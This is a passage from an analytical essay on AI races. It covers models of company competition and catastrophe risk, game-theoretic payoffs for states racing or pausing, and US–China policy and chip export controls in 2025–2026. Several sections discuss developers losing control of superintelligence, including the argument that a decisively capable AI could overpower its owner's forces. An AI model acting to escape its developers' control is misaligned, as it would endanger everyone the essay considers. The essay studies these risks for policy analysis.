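| They choose separately, but speed does not help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets the pace | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
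| A common rule may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The risk is about 69 percentage points higher when companies race than under the common rule. Removing the contest first eliminates 63 of those points, or 91%. But if the companies first count all the harm they do, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest after that accounts for only 39% of the difference. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest accounts for 65% of the difference.

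The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A company that ignores two-thirds of the harm it causes will run three times as much total risk for the same private gain, and the prize makes that gain much larger. So 91% of the danger can't be attributed to the contest. Either force alone leads to far slower development than both together.

The common rule is the pace that would suit the companies best. Even with the public's losses left out of Gan's calculation, they would take 69 months instead of 18. But the model also leaves out what customers would lose by waiting years for better AI, and the money the companies earn from customers along the way.

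A research share of 0.06% is almost a complete stop. The companies can still finish in 69 months only because their compute in the model doubles every six months, which gives them almost 3,000 times as much by the end. A rule that allowed a one-year delay would be easier to imagine, but it would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

### What the numbers depend on

The 18 months, the 75% and the effect of safety research come from judgments in a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan describes them as illustrative, so these probabilities are not forecasts.

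Gan also assumes that racing companies spend half their compute on capability research, then sets the strength of the contest to whatever value makes them choose that share. The exercise therefore shows that if companies raced this fast while facing this much danger, impatience and the hazard externality would not be enough to explain it. It does not show that a prize drives real companies.

Another possible explanation is that the companies believe the danger is smaller. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed from 75% to 25%, the value of a month falls from 8.3% to 1.7%. The contest then accounts for 69% of the difference if it is removed first and 20% if it is removed second. The average is 44%, so the hazard externality accounts for the larger share on average. The common rule still reduces the risk from 25% to 3.8%.

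Below about 11.8%, the calibration fails because no strength of contest makes companies settle on the assumed half. They would go faster even if speed did nothing to help them win the prize. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median probabilities of catastrophe of 5% to 10%, which are below that threshold. The comparison isn't exact, because the surveys did not ask about a takeoff at full speed, which should be more dangerous. But it suggests that people with fairly ordinary views of AI risk might hurry without much of a contest.

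The calibration also fails if the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months. The same total danger is then spread over less time, so each month with a dangerous model is worse, and slowing down helps less. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this period range from 9 to 18 months, so the problem affects part of the plausible range. If Gan keeps the strength of the contest at its original value instead of refitting it, companies facing a takeoff of 9 or 12 months put all the compute they can into research. They still race, but the assumption that they would settle on one half no longer holds.

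The most important assumption may be that safety knowledge grows with time. If safety research taught the companies nothing, delay would only mean longer exposure, and companies would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. Someone who expects little from safety research before the most capable models exist should therefore give the 69 months much less weight.

### Sharing discoveries, and adding competitors

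One of Gan's stranger results is that the companies slow down if each shares every discovery about making AI more capable as soon as it makes one. All three are then always equally advanced, so if one does enough extra research to bring progress forward by a month, its rivals advance a month sooner too. Its chance of winning the prize is still one third, but the danger rises as much as if all three had sped up separately, and its own business is at stake. Each company therefore has the same reasons for speed and caution as the industry as a whole, and in the model they choose the same pace as under the common rule.

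In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that know their rivals' capabilities know who is ahead, but those behind can catch up only by taking risks. Full publication is different because it removes the lead altogether.

Real companies would find it hard to meet the conditions. If a company publishes three months late, it has a three-month head start, and part of the contest returns, as it does if the company keeps some of its research private. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who can use what a company publishes. The model has no terrorists or criminals who might misuse a published discovery, because the catastrophe in it is the developer losing control. The result is a good reason to think that secrecy encourages racing, but a weak argument for publishing everything about dangerous systems.

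The number of competitors matters in Gan's model for much the same reason as in Armstrong and colleagues'. With two companies, each uses 11% of its compute for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With four, each uses the maximum of 95%, and the chance is 81%. When a rival is added, each company has one more competitor to take the prize from and bears a smaller share of the harm it causes by speeding up.

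These figures are based on the assumption that a given pace creates the same total risk however many companies there are. If each new company adds risk of its own, the companies may slow down a little in response, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a related conclusion. According to Gan, it finds that splitting an industry into more companies shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. In Gan's model, each new company brings its own compute, so total resources also grow. The agreement between the two models suggests that the extra compute is not the only reason fragmentation is dangerous.

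In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams can lower the risk in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. In most other cases fewer teams are safer, so they suggest encouraging groups to merge.

A merger would have drawbacks that none of these models includes, such as higher prices and the power of the remaining company. It might also improve safety less than the models imply. Askell and colleagues note that a company that could keep out all future competitors would probably have weaker market incentives to make its product safe, because dissatisfied customers could not switch to a competitor.

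### Competition can also make products safer

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches an apparently opposite result. Tsoy considers one company that provides a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. The chatbot saves the agencies money, but it might give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which would damage the agency's reputation. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for further safety training.

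The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each agency over the price of access. Next, the agencies choose their own safety spending and compete for customers. Tsoy finds that the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximize their combined profits.

Companies in Tsoy's model spend too much on safety, from the industry's point of view, for a reason similar to why those in Gan's model move too fast, which is that it wins them business from competitors. Accidents cost an agency money, so a safer chatbot lowers its costs and helps it take customers from other agencies. The agency counts these customers as a gain, although the industry as a whole has no more customers than before. Competition strengthens whatever helps a company win customers, which can be safety if the company pays for its own accidents.

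By contrast, the company that provides the underlying model does safety training that helps all the agencies, but it can recover only part of the benefit through the fees it negotiates, so it may invest too little. Tsoy also considers making the provider liable for accidents and finds the case similar. Minimum safety standards do raise investment in Tsoy's analysis, although very strict ones reduce profits and could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

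Tsoy's model differs from the models of a race in several of its assumptions. It deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks and considers smaller errors that more training data can reduce. The businesses that deploy the AI pay for the accidents, whereas in a catastrophe much of the harm would fall on people who had no dealings with the companies. Safety costs money but takes no extra time, and there is no prize for being first. The main model also has only one AI provider, so there is no competition at the frontier.

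Both results can therefore be true of the same industry. A developer may work hard to stop its chatbot from insulting people, because its business customers notice insults and can switch to a competitor, yet still spend too little on preventing a loss of control. Its record on everyday errors would then be weak evidence of how it handles the larger danger.

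## Why do states race, and would winning make them safer?

Governments have a reason to race that companies lack. A company that falls behind may lose its customers or go bankrupt, but the police and the courts still protect its owners. No higher authority protects a state from a stronger rival. Each government may therefore want better AI than its neighbours have, even if it has no wish to attack them.

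### The security dilemma

Political scientists call this problem the security dilemma. In the classic account, *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), much of what a state does to make itself safer leaves other states less safe.

Suppose a government builds an AI system to find weaknesses in its own computer networks. The same system could find weaknesses in a neighbour's. The neighbour can't be sure what the system is for, and a hostile government might one day replace a peaceful one, so the neighbour builds a similar system as a precaution. The first government sees a possible new threat and expands its programme. Both have spent money and have more to fear than when they started. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later article on Jervis's work, stresses that this process can lead states with compatible goals into competition and even war.

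According to Jervis, the security dilemma is milder when defending is easier than attacking, and when preparing to defend looks different from preparing to attack. AI meets the second condition poorly. Its civilian and military uses are closely integrated and often work identically, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from Perry World House and RAND. To tell these uses apart, an inspector would need access to a country's military and economic secrets.

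Analysts disagree about whether AI favours attack or defence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports fears that AI could help states invent biological weapons, find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat these capabilities. But a state that merely suspects its rival is close to acquiring one may be quick to strike in a crisis.

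Because a rival's AI is hard to assess, two states might also go to war with each believing it will probably win. For example, one might not know that the other has already broken into its computer systems. Ordinary caution can add to the confusion because, as *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* observes, one country's reasonable hedging looks like aggression to another.

Belief in a large first-mover advantage makes all of this worse, because a state that waits for better information may act too late. Investment theory normally predicts delay when a technology is very uncertain, yet the United States and China are accelerating their investment in AI while acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe. Tan's *The Suicide Region* explains this as a preemption game, in which the fear that a rival will move first can outweigh the value of waiting. The explanation requires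 both governments to think that coming second would leave them much worse off, but it doesn't require China to be racing towards AGI in particular, which is disputed.

### Leaders, laggards and what they know

The security dilemma explains why states compete, but not how much safety they give up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a leader and a laggard in a technology that creates risks for both, such as a crisis that escalates by accident. The states can deploy the technology before learning how to minimise those risks.

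If the states are only moderately hostile, or if the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. If the states are highly hostile and the laggard is capable, it may use the technology while still behind. A big lead is therefore most reassuring when the rival is weak or not very hostile. Americans who want to win the race usually want to beat China, which they regard as both capable and hostile.

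*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models how the danger depends on what states know about each other. In the model, states race to deploy a powerful military technology, and each can gain performance by giving up safety. A disaster would affect them all. The paper compares three cases: nobody knows any state's capability, each state knows only its own, or everyone knows everyone's.

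Revealing capabilities has two opposite effects. States compete less if they discover they are far apart, and the weaker one may give up, but they cut safety drastically to win if they discover they are close. Which effect is larger depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of victory. A contest to disarm an enemy before it can respond would be highly decisive, whereas a contest for export markets would not. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Revealing capabilities is safer than keeping them secret unless the race is highly decisive.

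In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins, so the race is as decisive as possible. This may help explain why public knowledge could be more dangerous than private knowledge in the model. The lesson for states is that better intelligence about a rival can calm a race or make it more reckless, depending on what it reveals.

A state that overestimates its rival may invest too much in performance and too little in safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate some of these dynamics with the wartime race for the first nuclear bomb. Allied physicists feared a German lead, but Germany never came close to building a bomb.

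### The case for winning

Many people who want their country to win accept that advanced AI is dangerous. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States needed a "healthy lead" so that it could use part of that lead for safety work at the critical moment. A country that is two years ahead can stop for six months of testing and still finish first, which a two-week lead wouldn't allow. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this, since a leader whose position everyone knows can be only as careful as its lead allows. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes the plan as one in which the United States would then rely on its strength to oversee an international safety regime.

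Advocates of racing also think it matters greatly who wins. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which opposes racing, calls this fear reasonable because such a system could coerce and manipulate people. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

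If one country holds back, another may take its place. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for a ban on superintelligence until the public supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, replied that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had just announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The think tank argued that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage.

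Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, oppose racing but give an example that shows why this reasoning is persuasive. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, and it considers the resulting Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control. Building then carries a 10% risk of the worst outcome, compared with 20% for stopping, so a government that cares only about its own survival will build.

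The result depends on the 20% chance that China would go ahead after an American halt. If that chance were below 10%, stopping would be safer. The case for racing is therefore much weaker if China's programme is mainly a response to the American one. The result also rests on the assumption that the danger is over once the United States has built the system and kept control of it.

### Would a faster race be a safer one?

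The political scientist Sarah Kreps makes a different argument for speed in the Perry World House and RAND volume. She thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when states know something important is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got, and that shortening this period would leave fewer chances for a fatal mistake. She compares the period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to repeated crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

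Kreps also expects AGI to help governments understand each other. A system could forecast the economic effects of sanctions, for example, or the chance that a conflict between smaller allies would escalate. States and companies could keep their own systems but agree on how to test them and present their forecasts. Rivals might then roughly agree on what would start a war, even if they disagreed about much else.

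Kreps acknowledges that her argument depends on transparency. She assumes that governments and competing companies can follow one another's progress through published test results and visible use of compute. But a state that discloses its progress may lose out to one that doesn't, and she thinks China might see an advantage in secrecy. The volume's editors ask whether competitive pressure would make transparency less likely, in which case racing faster would undermine the transparency that is supposed to make it safe.

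Transparency might not be enough, because in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, transparency makes closely matched states more reckless. The crises in Korea and Cuba also complicate the Cold War comparison. Both came after the two superpowers had tested nuclear weapons, so an earlier Soviet bomb would not obviously have prevented them.

Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so she may have a much slower race in mind than others do. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who wrote the volume's opposing chapter, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He thinks the pace itself is dangerous because it encourages companies and countries to cut corners and makes international crises likely. Kreps's argument is most convincing if the race is quick and open and the rivals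 are not too close, but governments can't count on those conditions.

### If the prize is decisive

Katzke and Futerman ask what would follow if the racers' main assumption were true. This assumption, much like the dominance doctrine, is that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. For that to happen, the system's capabilities would have to leap ahead before rivals could interfere. The system would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, the threat of retaliation that discourages nuclear powers from attacking one another.

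A rival that believed this would have a strong reason to attack before the project succeeded. It might use cyberattacks, or a limited strike on data centres and chip factories, and hope that the war stayed small. Katzke and Futerman see three ways in which the United States might race without much risk of such an attack:

- Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then they wouldn't be racing to build it, and the United States would have no need to beat them.
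- It might hide the project. But the energy use, supply chains and movements of researchers would be hard to conceal.
- China might expect to win. But then the race would be very close, and the United States would have no lead to spend on safety.

Preventive war is far from certain, even on these assumptions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that a cyberattack might not work, and that it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war to stop something that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips also comes from Taiwan, where the United States and China could already come into conflict for other reasons.

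A state that avoided war would still have to control the AI it had built. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is to lose control, but they argue that this would be both worse and more likely if AI is as militarily decisive as the racers assume. A system that could defeat any army could also defeat its owner's, and the sudden leap in capability that makes it decisive would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it.

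Controlling the system would also give a few people great power at home. Whoever controlled it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over fellow citizens as the country had over its enemies, and a coup would become much easier. Laws and elections might not restrain them, especially if they had built the system quickly and in secret. An American victory might therefore fail to protect liberal democracy, even though advocates give that protection as one of their main reasons for wanting to win.

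These dangers change the earlier example, in which the United States faced a 10% risk if it built superintelligence and a 20% risk if it stopped. If racing also carried a 10% risk of war and a 10% risk of losing its democracy, and the three risks were independent, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 27%. A government that considered all three equally bad would then do better to stop. The percentages are invented, but they show how much the case for racing depends on ignoring what might go wrong before and after the system is built.

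Katzke and Futerman's argument applies only to people who believe in a decisive prize. In his chapter of the Perry World House and RAND volume, Fearon argues that even with AGI, a state could neither reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons nor build a perfect defence against them. The defender could use decoys, for example, and the attacker could never fully test its plan. If he is right, states have less reason to attack each other's AI projects, but also less to gain from being first. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, warns that leaders act on their beliefs, so those who believe in a decisive prize might still attack.

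A government may also want a moderate lead in AI for ordinary economic and military reasons. Katzke and Futerman distinguish this goal from a race to superintelligence, and they don't say that pursuing a moderate lead is self-defeating.

### Leads that leak

A lead can provide time for safety work only if it lasts. Arbel and Tokson pointed out that published research and distillation already help rivals catch up. A government project would also be a target for spies. The most valuable target would be the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a rival needs to run the model. Even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. Brundage thinks leading AI companies are far from ready to stop sophisticated state attackers, and that other countries will therefore not be far behind and will be limited mainly by their computing power.

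Katzke and Futerman note that strict security has drawbacks. Isolating the computers and watching the staff closely might put off the best researchers, and gathering everything in one place would make it easier to destroy in a single attack. By racing, the United States would therefore either speed up its rivals, if they can steal the research, or give them more reason to attack, if they can't.

Theft can also make the leader less careful. A government that plans to pause AI development for six months may change its mind if it suspects that a rival has just stolen its best model.

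A state can also prepare for a world in which it doesn't win. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should put avoiding strategic disaster ahead of winning, whatever course AI development takes. Under their strategy, the country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter hostile military AI. This would make coming second less frightening, but a rival might not be able to tell such countermeasures from preparations for an attack.

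### One rivalry, two games

People who think a race is inevitable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, the textbook collective action problem, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does. RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) traces this thought experiment to RAND's own work in the 1950s. The two companies that could each take care or rush were not in a prisoner's dilemma but in an assurance game, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma, because each would have held back if it had trusted the other to do the same.

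*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same two states can be in either game. Each state chooses to race, which is faster but may end in a loss of control, or to pause, which is slower but makes its AI safe. An invented example with simpler numbers than the paper's shows how this works.

A state gets 100 if it builds superintelligence first and keeps control of it, and 0 if its rival does. Both get −400 if either loses control. If both race or both pause, they are equally likely to finish first, but if only one races, it wins 80% of the time. Only a winner that raced might lose control, and the two states agree on how likely it would be to do so.

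Suppose they both think it is 5% likely. A racing winner can then expect 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 400 = 75. A state that races alone wins 80% of the time, so racing is worth 60 to it. That is more than the 50 it would get if both paused. The other payoffs follow in the same way:

| | Disaster 5% likely | Disaster 15% likely | Disaster 30% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50 each | 50 each | 50 each |
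| One races alone | 60 | 20 | −40 |
| One pauses alone | 4 | −28 | −76 |
| Both race | 27.5 each | −17.5 each | −85 each |
| Best choice if the rival pauses | Race | Pause | Pause |
| Best choice if the rival races | Race | Race | Pause |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Pausing is always best |

The columns differ only in what the two countries believe about the risk. If they put it below 7.5%, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Between 7.5% and about 23%, they are in an assurance game. Above that, each would pause even if the other raced.

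Within the assurance game, states also need less trust when the risk is higher. If they think disaster is 10% likely, a state should pause only if it is at least 63% sure that its rival will. At 15%, it needs to be only 26% sure. Katzke and Futerman likewise argue that when a race is very dangerous, states can cooperate even with far from perfect ways of checking on each other.

But Katzke and Futerman go too far when they say that a "non-negligible probability" of such dangers would make both countries prefer not to develop superintelligence. A 5% chance of a disaster is not negligible, yet each state in the example still races, even though the disaster would do four times as much harm as winning would do good. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example of a government that builds despite a 10% risk.

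Roussel and colleagues fix the risk of disaster from racing at 15% and vary how bad the disaster is. Applying their formulas to two equally capable states that see second place as worthless gives a prisoner's dilemma if the disaster is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, the states face an assurance game, and above that pausing is always best. If a small advantage has less effect on who wins, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. This fits Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

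RAND research suggests the same. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon include states' beliefs about costs in their model. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to the model could create conditions for cooperation.

### How bad is second place?

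A state's decision to race also depends on how bad it thinks losing would be. If each state in the example thought that losing to its rival was as bad as the disaster itself, its payoff from a safe defeat would be −400 instead of 0. The two states would then be in a prisoner's dilemma as long as they thought the chance of disaster was below 37.5%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control, much as people who said "Better dead than Red" considered defeat worse than nuclear war. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when he discussed the fear that the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk the end of mankind.

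A pause in this example only delays the contest, since one of the states still wins. That is little help to a government that considers any defeat ruinous. Such a government might prefer a pause that left neither side with superintelligence, or some assurance about how the winner would behave.

The two states may also disagree about the danger. If one thinks disaster is 5% likely and the other 15%, the first will race whatever its rival does. The second would prefer that both pause, but it will also race if it understands its rival's view. If the second state instead thought disaster was 30% likely, it would pause alone and probably lose the race.

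Roussel and colleagues believe that concern about losing control of AI is rising, and that this would bring a pause closer. They cite public letters, opinion polls, the declaration 28 countries signed at Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, and the safety institutes governments later set up. Some of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a pause, and their paper has not been peer-reviewed. Little of their evidence concerns what American and Chinese leaders now think. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published later in 2026, finds that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers intended. As long as one of the two governments thinks the danger is small, greater fear in the other won't be enough to stop the race.

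## How do market competition and state rivalry feed each other?

The models of company races leave out governments, and the models of state races leave out companies by treating each country as a single player. But Schim van der Loeff and colleagues made a claim about the two races together. The combination is worse than two separate contests only if competition between companies makes states race harder or regulate less, or if rivalry between states makes companies race harder.

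Market competition and state rivalry could feed each other in several ways. Companies and officials can point to a foreign rival to argue against rules at home. Governments can support AI companies they regard as national assets. When one state tries to hold back another's companies, the other state may respond by building up its own industry.

### China as a reason not to regulate

On 12 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google's parent company, said they supported a coordinated slowdown of AI development. President Trump replied the next day that people were "bringing up things that won't happen". He repeated that the United States had to outpace China (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026, *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*). At a summit in Shenzhen, China, in November, he said the United States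 opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, although VOA also quotes him as saying "we have to watch it".

The Trump administration has also used the AI race as an argument against state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge these laws in court and barred states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws on AI development. It objected to laws that could "act contrary to the United States' national strategy to achieve global AI dominance" (Common Dreams, *Trump AI Framework Would Deliver 'Big Tech's Top Policy Priority'*). David Sacks said a patchwork of 50 state regimes would "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race" (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026).

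Officials certainly make the argument, but it is harder to say how much effect it has. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed that large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents to the state. His bill cleared a Utah House committee without dissent. In February 2026 a White House office wrote to the state Senate's leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). This is a clear case of federal pressure. But Fiefia told reporters for NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) that the White House had given no explanation beyond saying that the bill went against its AI agenda. Neither account of the letter mentions China, though concern about China may have played a part.

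Lobbyists also have other reasons to oppose regulation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, wants a single national standard. Its president has called it urgent to advance American leadership in AI, but most of the group's case is about cost. It estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mainly because faster adoption of AI would bring in more tax. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure rests on the association's assumptions. When the group asked Connecticut's governor to veto an AI law, it warned of a "fragmented regulatory environment". Companies would probably lobby against 50 sets of rules even if China had no AI industry.

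The argument also applies to rivals other than China. A Chatham House paper on international cooperation reports that France and Germany, worried about competitiveness, successfully lobbied to weaken the EU AI Act's requirements for the models on which other AI products are built. It also describes a wider European shift from safety towards competitiveness, which it attributes to pressure from industry, fear of an American backlash and anxiety about growth.

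The argument also fails fairly often. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Connecticut's governor signed the law that the trade group wanted him to veto. By June 2026 states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, one of the two sponsors of the leading House bill began rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive.

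Colorado is a more ambiguous case. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's AI law, and in May 2026 Colorado replaced it with a weaker one before any court had ruled (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but the timing alone does not prove it.

### Companies as national assets

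Chatham House's 2026 analysis of defence technology uses the term "patriotic tech" for the growing closeness between AI companies and governments. Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have all sought contracts with the US defence department and allied ministries, and present their work as support for American objectives. Investors have become more sceptical that spending on frontier AI will pay off. Chatham House suggests that governments may feel pressure to keep the market afloat for strategic reasons, which would prolong high spending.

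If that happened, rivalry between states would weaken one of the usual limits on a commercial race, which is that companies run out of money. But Chatham House calls its conclusions speculative, and the sums involved give some reason for doubt. The Pentagon's $1.8 billion request for AI in 2024 was well under 1% of the more than $300 billion that large American technology companies invested in data centres and other infrastructure in 2025. Even contracts several times as large would not replace private investment on this scale. A government rescue, or even the expectation of one, might do so, but it is unclear whether investors are counting on a rescue.

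Chatham House also suggests that if the market fell anyway, countries might compete over cheaper open-source models and over putting AI to use, and focus less on building the most advanced systems. State rivalry would continue, but it would advance the frontier more slowly.

The US government has promised to speed up the building of AI infrastructure, but its support has limits. In March 2026, during a backlash against data centres and rising electricity prices, it had AI companies sign voluntary pledges to build their own power plants.

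Political protection is easier to document. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, resigned in November 2026 amid reports that a foreign intelligence agency had targeted him. The board said it did not intend to bring him back. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the board reinstated him within a week, after President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors. Huang had cultivated a close relationship with Trump, so personal loyalty may have motivated the intervention as much as national strategy did.

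Government customers can also put pressure on companies. When Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the government responded by putting the company on a supply-chain blacklist, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Anthropic sued. Other developers that hope for defence contracts now have a commercial reason to set fewer limits. The dispute is one of the few documented cases in which a state's military aims worked directly against a developer's restrictions, although Anthropic did not give in.

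### The struggle over chips

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The US government later extended the restrictions to more chips, more manufacturing tools and many more Chinese companies. In April 2025 it banned the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China to satisfy the earlier limits. China retaliated with export bans on critical minerals and rare earths, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*.

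Trump partly reversed the policy in December 2025, after a meeting with President Xi and months of lobbying by Huang. He agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip that is now two generations behind the company's best. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the January 2026 rule limited each exporter's shipments to China to half the number of chips it sent to American customers, required testing by independent laboratories in the United States, and imposed a 25% tariff on chips that passed through the country on their way to China. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May.

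None of them had shipped by then. Deliveries were still negligible in July, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). The first H200s arrived in August, under import licences that China's government granted case by case. In November around 600,000 of the chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000. Nvidia then announced on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China.

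Chinese companies faced growing demand for computing power, but China's government turned down most of the H200 chips because it wants to depend less on American technology, as Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports. This is good evidence that rivalry encourages a state to build its own supply. Washington had banned one chip in April and permitted a better one in December, so Chinese officials had little reason to assume that the permission would last. But in 2017, five years before the controls, Beijing had already set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI, so the controls probably strengthened its wish for independence rather than creating it.

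The refusal also bears on whether China is racing to AGI. A government that expected the first country with AGI to gain permanent dominance would be unlikely to leave 600,000 useful H200s in storage. Beijing acted as if building a domestic chip industry mattered more than having faster models now. However, Chinese developers could also rent time on restricted chips in overseas data centres, so the refusal may have reduced their computing power by less than 600,000 chips' worth. The US government issued a rule against such rentals on 16 November, and China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures.

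It is much less clear whether the controls slowed Chinese AI or spurred it on. The Cairo Review essay, whose author opposes the controls, argues that they failed because DeepSeek released strong models despite them and Huawei set about rebuilding the entire Chinese chip supply chain. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took the opposite view in May 2025, saying DeepSeek "might become a closer competitor" if it had as much compute as it wanted. Clark is not neutral, since his company competes with DeepSeek and had urged the White House two months earlier to keep the controls strict. Neither side can show what Chinese developers would have built with unrestricted access to American chips.

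Both could be right, because a shortage of chips can slow the development of models while giving Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise lose to Nvidia. Domestic chips dominated the Chinese market by August 2026, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). American controls alone do not explain this, since Beijing was also limiting imports by then.

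The H200 licences fit poorly with the claim that any delay at home could give China the lead. An official who believed that would have little reason to approve the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies. The licences make more sense if winning means market share, as it did for Sacks. Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible for export controls, defended the sales by saying they would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem".

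Companies disagree about export controls on chips in ways that match their commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, argued for keeping chips from them. Both companies may be sincere, but the rivalry with China gave each a patriotic argument for its position.

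Competition between companies can also make it easier for a state to impose export controls. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Nvidia's interim chief executive replied that so many customers were waiting for its newest chips that the rule would not affect total revenue, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If she was right, other buyers' hurry to get chips removed much of Nvidia's financial reason to resist the rule.

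Disputes over copied models are a weaker link between market competition and state rivalry. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of training their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models, which gives American officials a reason to restrict access to models as well as chips. Losing that access might force Chinese developers to do more original research, or it might lead them to do less because they would have less to learn from.

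### Cases in which someone braked

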